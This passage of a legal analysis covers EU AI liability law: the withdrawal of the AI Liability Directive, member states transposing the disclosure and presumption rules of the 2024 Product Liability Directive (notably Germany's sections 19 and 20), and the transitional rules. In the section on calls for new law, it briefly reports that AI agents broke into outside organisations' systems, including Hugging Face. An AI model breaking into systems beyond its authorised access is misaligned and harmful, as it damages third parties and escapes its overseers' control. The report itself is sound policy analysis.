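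The delay probably affects product liability claims less than one would expect from the dates. Medical device law already requires manufacturers to keep technical files, which claimants can request under Article 9. Many stand-alone high-risk systems rank job applicants or assess benefit claims, and the 2024 Directive does not cover the financial loss or discrimination they typically cause. The delay matters more for stand-alone systems that can injure people, such as software that decides which emergency patients doctors treat first.

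Other amendments may permanently reduce the records available. According to White & Case, smaller companies may use simplified technical documentation. The firm also says that a component that only assists users or optimises performance does not automatically count as a safety component if its failure creates no health or safety risk. Separate legislation will set the high-risk rules for AI in machinery, which could include some industrial robots.

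### The withdrawal of the proposal

The AI Liability Directive made little progress in the European Parliament or in the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Parliament's online history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, describes only preliminary discussions in a Council working group. Parliament suspended its own work until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and in July 2024 the European Commission supplied a version adapted to the Act's final wording. In September 2024 a study by Parliament's research service recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and other software, and making it a directly applicable regulation instead of a directive.

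The European Commission announced the planned withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, adopted on 11 February 2025. It gave "no foreseeable agreement" as the reason and said it would assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach. The announcement followed an AI summit in Paris at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), a legal commentary, says American influence is possible but notes that the proposal had poor prospects before the summit. The slow progress in the Council supports this view.

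Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). In 2022, however, the European Commission had warned that businesses would face 27 different liability regimes without EU action, and estimated that its proposal would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. The proposal did leave room for fragmentation, because it set only a minimum standard and let member states keep rules more favourable to claimants, but withdrawing it removed even that minimum. Fragmentation was a better reason to adopt the regulation that Parliament's researchers had suggested than to have no EU law.

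Parliament was divided. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Axel Voss, the German centre-right member in charge of the proposal, warned of a "Wild West" in AI liability. The Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei saw the withdrawal as a setback for Europe's influence on AI governance. Voss's own group, the European People's Party, wanted an assessment before any new legislation. It opposed the proposal in the Internal Market Committee, as did the liberal Renew group and the right-wing Patriots. In May 2025 that committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose its rejection.

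The European Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published it in the Official Journal on 6 October, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025). The Legal Affairs Committee voted against challenging the decision in court on 3 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

### Calls for a new law in October 2026

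The issue returned in 2026 after AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, broke into outside organisations' computer systems. In a plenary debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that AI companies should be liable just as the maker of an exploding phone charger is. She asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules.

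Kokalari's reply does not address compensation. Fines under the AI Act may punish a company but do not compensate its victims, as Benifei pointed out in an interview cited by Soares (2026) in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. Van Sparrentak's comparison is also incomplete, because the 2024 Directive already applies the same liability rules to AI systems as to phone chargers when either injures people or damages their property.

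Her demand about testing addresses a larger gap. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As a company, Hugging Face cannot claim under the 2024 Directive, and a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it did not place the product on the market. Reviving the 2022 text would probably not cover such incidents either, since Article 3 applied only to high-risk systems and the AI Act generally excludes testing before a system is on the market.

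Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal for the European Commission in the debate. Soares quotes him as blaming "a big reluctance by the Council" and saying that the AI Act and the 2024 Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. The Commission had not published a replacement proposal by early December 2026.

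## National laws putting Article 9 into effect, 2025 to December 2026

An injured person can rely on Article 9 against a private company only through national law, which all 27 member states must pass by 9 December 2026. At least four had done so by early December: Hungary, Lithuania, Croatia and Germany.

### Progress in the member states

The law firm Reed Smith published the last full count in late summer, in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Three countries had completed transposition, twelve had prepared draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Hungary's parliament adopted its law on 16 December 2025, Lithuania's did so on 25 June 2026, and Croatia followed on 7 July.

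Two countries have since moved forward. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced on the website of the Bundestag, the German parliament, that it would vote on 8 October. A press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that the law passed that week. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but, as Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December, had no government bill in parliament. Updating the count for these two countries alone gives the following picture:

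| Status | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed (4) | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law (12) | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps (6) | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress (5) | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The four countries known to have adopted laws have roughly 100 million of the EU's 450 million inhabitants, most of them in Germany. Others may have adopted laws too, since Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to do so in the autumn.

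### Sections 19 and 20 of the German law

Germany replaced its 1989 Product Liability Act with a new act of the same name. Section 19 covers disclosure and section 20 covers presumptions. The Bundestag's Legal Affairs Committee issued a recommendation before the vote, so the enacted text may differ in detail from the government's bill of February 2026. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the enacted law lets courts order companies to disclose relevant information and applies from 9 December.

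Section 19 of the German bill follows Article 9 closely, except that a party must disclose evidence only if a court orders it. In its explanatory notes, the government adopts the standard from the Federal Court of Justice's 2023 cartel judgment for the plausibility threshold, as Egner and Matheis had expected. The notes do not bind the courts, but judges often consult them.

The bill applies the court procedures of Germany's Trade Secrets Act to trade secrets. A judge can classify information as confidential if it may be a trade secret. Anyone who receives it through the case must keep it confidential and may not use it elsewhere, even after the case ends, and the court can penalise breaches. Outsiders who are entitled to see the court file receive a redacted version. The judge can also limit access to documents and hearings to a few people, but must admit at least one person from each side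 as well as its lawyers.

Under section 20, the court presumes a defect if the defendant disobeys a disclosure order. The government made two further choices on the presumptions:

- It reads "damage" in Article 10 as the initial injury. In the example of the insulin app, the court could presume that the excessive dose caused Anna's collapse, but not that the collapse caused a later loss of earnings. Ordinary German law governs that second step and already allows the judge to estimate the loss.
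- It treats the rule on excessive difficulty as a lower standard of proof and not as a true presumption.

The second choice could disadvantage claimants. To rebut a presumption, a defendant has to prove the opposite, whereas under a lower standard of proof, casting doubt on the likelihood that the claimant has shown may be enough. But the notes also state that a defendant can rebut the "presumptions and assumptions" in section 20 under the normal rule, which requires proof of the opposite. German courts will have to decide which reading applies, and only the one that requires defendants to prove the opposite clearly matches Article 10.

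Authorised medicines remain outside Germany's new act. Germany already had a special liability regime for them in 1985, and the 2024 Directive lets member states keep such regimes. A patient harmed by a medicine like the one in *Novo Nordisk* therefore still uses the separate right to information that the Court of Justice approved in that case.

### The government's cost estimate

The government expects disclosure to cost state courts about €35,000 a year and companies about €26,000. It roughly estimated that there would be 10,000 product liability cases a year and assumed that a party would request disclosure in one in ten. Each of these 1,000 requests would take a court 30 minutes, at €69.30 an hour, and a company 40 minutes, at €38.60 an hour. The government expects the courts to spend almost as much, about €34,000, on publishing their appeal judgments in product liability cases.

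The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, considered all these assumptions too low. It argued that claimants lose nothing by requesting disclosure, so well over 10% may do so, and that easier claims should lead to more lawsuits. It added that hearing the other side and processing the documents could take 30 minutes before the judge has decided anything. The government kept its figures, replying that product liability cases had so far been rare and that section 142 of the Code of Civil Procedure already allowed comparable orders.

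The Bundesrat is surely right that 40 minutes is too short. A company cannot search a support database, remove customers' names and explain a server log in that time, and the government accepts in its own notes that defendants may have to compile new documents. The reference to section 142 is not very convincing either, because the government describes section 19 in the same notes as going further in some respects.

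The amounts remain modest even on much higher assumptions. If parties requested disclosure in half of the 10,000 cases, and each request took a court five hours and a company 20, the cost at the same hourly rates would be about €1.7 million a year for the courts and €3.9 million for companies. Neither calculation includes fees for outside lawyers and experts, which could well be the largest expense.

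### Speculative requests and trade secrets

In its comments on the justice ministry's draft of September 2025, the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry, DIHK (2025), agreed that product liability law needed updating, but argued that disclosure contradicts basic principles of German civil procedure and would force companies to prepare costly documentation in response to speculative requests. It also found the safeguards for trade secrets inadequate. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) made similar points about the bill in a June 2026 lobby register entry, *Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts wird kritisch gesehen* (2026). It welcomed the absence of stricter national rules but warned of abusive claims.

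The Bundesrat wanted two additions to section 19, both following German cartel law. One would have expressly ruled out searches for facts irrelevant to the claim or the defence. The other would have required each party to describe the evidence as precisely as it reasonably could, based on the facts accessible to it.

The government rejected both as unnecessary because, in its view, the requirements of relevance, plausibility and proportionality already rule out speculative requests. It also feared that banning one kind of speculative search would lead courts to ask whether other kinds were allowed.

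The first addition would have changed little, but the second could have been useful to both sides. Maximum harmonisation did not prevent it, because recital 43 leaves it to national law to decide how specific a request must be. The Bundesrat also worded it to allow for claimants who may be unable to name a document they have never seen. Without such a rule, a court may apply the strict practice under section 142, especially as the government wrote that courts should probably reject unspecific requests anyway.

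*Anlagenkonvolut zum Wortprotokoll der 31. Sitzung vom 13. April 2026* (Kulaga, Methmann and colleagues, 2026) contains the statements five experts submitted for the Legal Affairs Committee's hearing on 13 April 2026. Julian Kulaga presented DIHK's position. Wagner argued that disclosing evidence before trial can deter hopeless claims, which partly answers the fear of speculative lawsuits.

German rules on costs are another deterrent. A claimant must sue before requesting disclosure, and the losing party generally pays the court fees and the other side's statutory lawyers' fees. The Bundesrat's remark that a request has no drawback therefore applies only to claimants who have already taken the risk of suing. Legal expenses insurance or a litigation funder can remove much of that risk, so some speculative claims will probably still reach the courts.

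DIHK's concern about trade secrets seems weaker in product liability than in patent or cartel law. The claimant is usually a private individual, not a competitor, and can do little with a test report except show it to others, which the court can forbid. Participants in the German debate have largely overlooked a disadvantage of these restrictions. A lawyer who learns from confidential test records that a product is dangerous is not allowed to use them for the next injured client, who has to request the same documents again.

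### Differences between national laws

According to Reed Smith, some countries are writing new disclosure rules for product liability while others rely wholly or partly on their existing procedural law. The Belgian government has acknowledged that Article 9 goes beyond Article 877 of Belgium's Judicial Code. Article 877 lets a judge order the production of a document if there are serious, specific and consistent indications that a party or a third party holds it. This suits a claimant who knows that a particular test report exists better than one who needs the manufacturer to extract similar complaints from a database or explain the result in plain terms.

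A member state does not have to pass a new rule if its existing law already achieves what a directive requires and is clear enough for people to know their rights. A general power to order documents is probably not enough, because a judge can choose not to use it, whereas Article 9 requires disclosure once the conditions are met. A rule that merely lets the judge draw conclusions from a refusal to disclose is also not enough, because the directive requires the judge to presume a defect.

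By contrast, the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding words than "excessive difficulties" for the condition in Article 10(4), so claimants there may obtain a presumption more easily than elsewhere. Maximum harmonisation appears to rule this out, because Article 10(4) does not allow national deviations. Article 10(1) leaves the standard of proof to national law, but the degree of difficulty is a condition of the presumption, not part of that standard.

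A directive binds member states to a result but lets them use their own legal terms, so the wording alone does not settle whether a national law complies. A Swedish court could interpret a milder Swedish phrase to mean the same as "excessive". If it instead applied the phrase literally and granted a presumption when the difficulty was only considerable, a manufacturer would have a good argument that Swedish law breaches the directive. The dispute may well reach the Court of Justice, but the two countries could avoid it by copying the directive's wording.

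Other differences affect which documents are worth requesting. Germany keeps the state-of-science defence for most products, so research files showing what was known about a risk at the time may be decisive there. Finland will continue to exclude the defence, so such files may hardly matter. Denmark plans to keep its own fault-based liability for distributors, which it regards as outside the directive. If that is correct, Article 9 does not apply to such claims, and an injured person must rely on Danish procedural law to obtain evidence from the distributor.

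### Products released before 9 December 2026

The 2024 Directive originally applied to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 Directive to those released before that date. Read literally, neither covered products released on 9 December. Reed Smith reports that the EU has since corrected the text so that the new rules apply to products released after 8 December. The German bill had already avoided the gap by applying the old law to products released up to and including 8 December.

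Which law applies depends on when the product was released, not when the accident happened. If an AI system released in November 2026 injures someone in 2029, the old law applies and the injured person cannot use Article 9. According to the notes to the German bill, ordinary software updates do not change this. Only a substantial modification turns the system into a new product.

The bill refers to product safety law for the meaning of "substantial". Where safety law provides no test, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

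- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not provide for.
- It gives rise to a new or different kind of hazard, or makes the product riskier than before.

A program released in 2025 that examines X-rays for lung tumours would stay under the old law after a security patch in 2027. It would probably become a new product if an update in 2028 added the detection of bone fractures, which the original risk assessment did not cover, and doctors started to rely on it in emergencies. Recital 40 of the 2024 Directive treats such a product as released when the modification is actually made, and applies the same principle to an AI system that changes substantially through continuous learning. A patient whose fracture the updated program missed could seek disclosure under Article 9.

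Section 5 of the German bill is less clear about updates by the original manufacturer, because it covers only modifications made without the manufacturer's consent. But according to the notes, a substantial software update starts a new ten-year period for claims, and recital 40 does not distinguish between the manufacturer's updates and anyone else's. A German court should therefore apply the new law to both kinds of update.

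The test favours manufacturers that plan ahead, because a developer whose 2026 risk assessment already provides for extensive future updates can argue that none of them is substantial. The system might then remain under the old law for years. A claimant may need that risk assessment to show that the new law applies, but has a right to request it only under the new law. A court could solve this problem by ordering disclosure as soon as it is plausible that the update was substantial, since Article 9 requires only a plausible claim.

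### Claims in countries that miss the deadline

If a member state has no new law on 9 December, its old product liability law stays in force. The injured person cannot rely directly on Article 9 against a manufacturer, because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private parties. The Court of Justice established this in *Marshall* (1986) and confirmed it in *Faccini Dori* (1994). However, once the deadline has passed, a claimant can rely directly on a provision of the directive against a public body, such as a state university hospital that develops and supplies its own diagnostic software, if the provision is sufficiently clear and unconditional.

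Against a private manufacturer, a claimant's main remedy is to ask the court to interpret national law in line with the directive. Since *Marleasing* (1990), national courts have had to do this as far as possible, in light of the directive's wording and purpose. In Austria, for example, a court can already order a party to produce a relevant document and draw its own conclusions from a refusal. An Austrian judge could use this power whenever the conditions of Article 9 are met and treat an unexplained refusal as strong evidence of a defect, which would come close to the presumption in Article 10.

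Courts cannot interpret national law in a way that contradicts its clear wording. If a robotic lawnmower placed on the Austrian market in January 2027 destroys property worth €2,000, a court would have to apply the old law's €500 deduction from compensation for property damage. The owner would have to recover the remaining €500 from the Austrian state.

Such a claim rests on *Francovich* (1991), in which the Court of Justice held that a state must compensate individuals for losses caused by its failure to transpose a directive. The directive must be intended to give rights to individuals, the breach must be sufficiently serious, and it must have directly caused the loss. In *Dillenkofer* (1996) the Court ruled that taking no measures to transpose a directive by the deadline is in itself a serious breach.

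The lawnmower's owner can easily prove the loss. This is harder for someone who lost a case for lack of disclosure, because they would have to show that they would have won with the manufacturer's documents, which they have never seen. State liability is therefore a poor substitute for Article 9, although it may put some pressure on governments. The European Commission can also take a late member state to the Court of Justice and ask for financial penalties, but these go to the EU budget, not to injured people.

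Some claimants may do better to sue abroad. A person injured in Austria can generally sue a German manufacturer in Germany, where the court applies its own rules of procedure and could order disclosure under section 19. But Austrian law would normally govern the claim itself, including any presumptions, so a manufacturer that disobeyed the order might still avoid the presumption of a defect.

A delay of a few months will probably affect few people. A product released after 8 December first has to injure someone, who then has to find a lawyer and sue, and by then many of the missing laws should be in force. New procedural rules usually also apply to pending cases, so a claimant who sued early might still obtain disclosure. The risk is greater in countries that had not published a draft by late summer, such as Spain and Portugal, because the old law could still apply there when the first cases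 reach trial.
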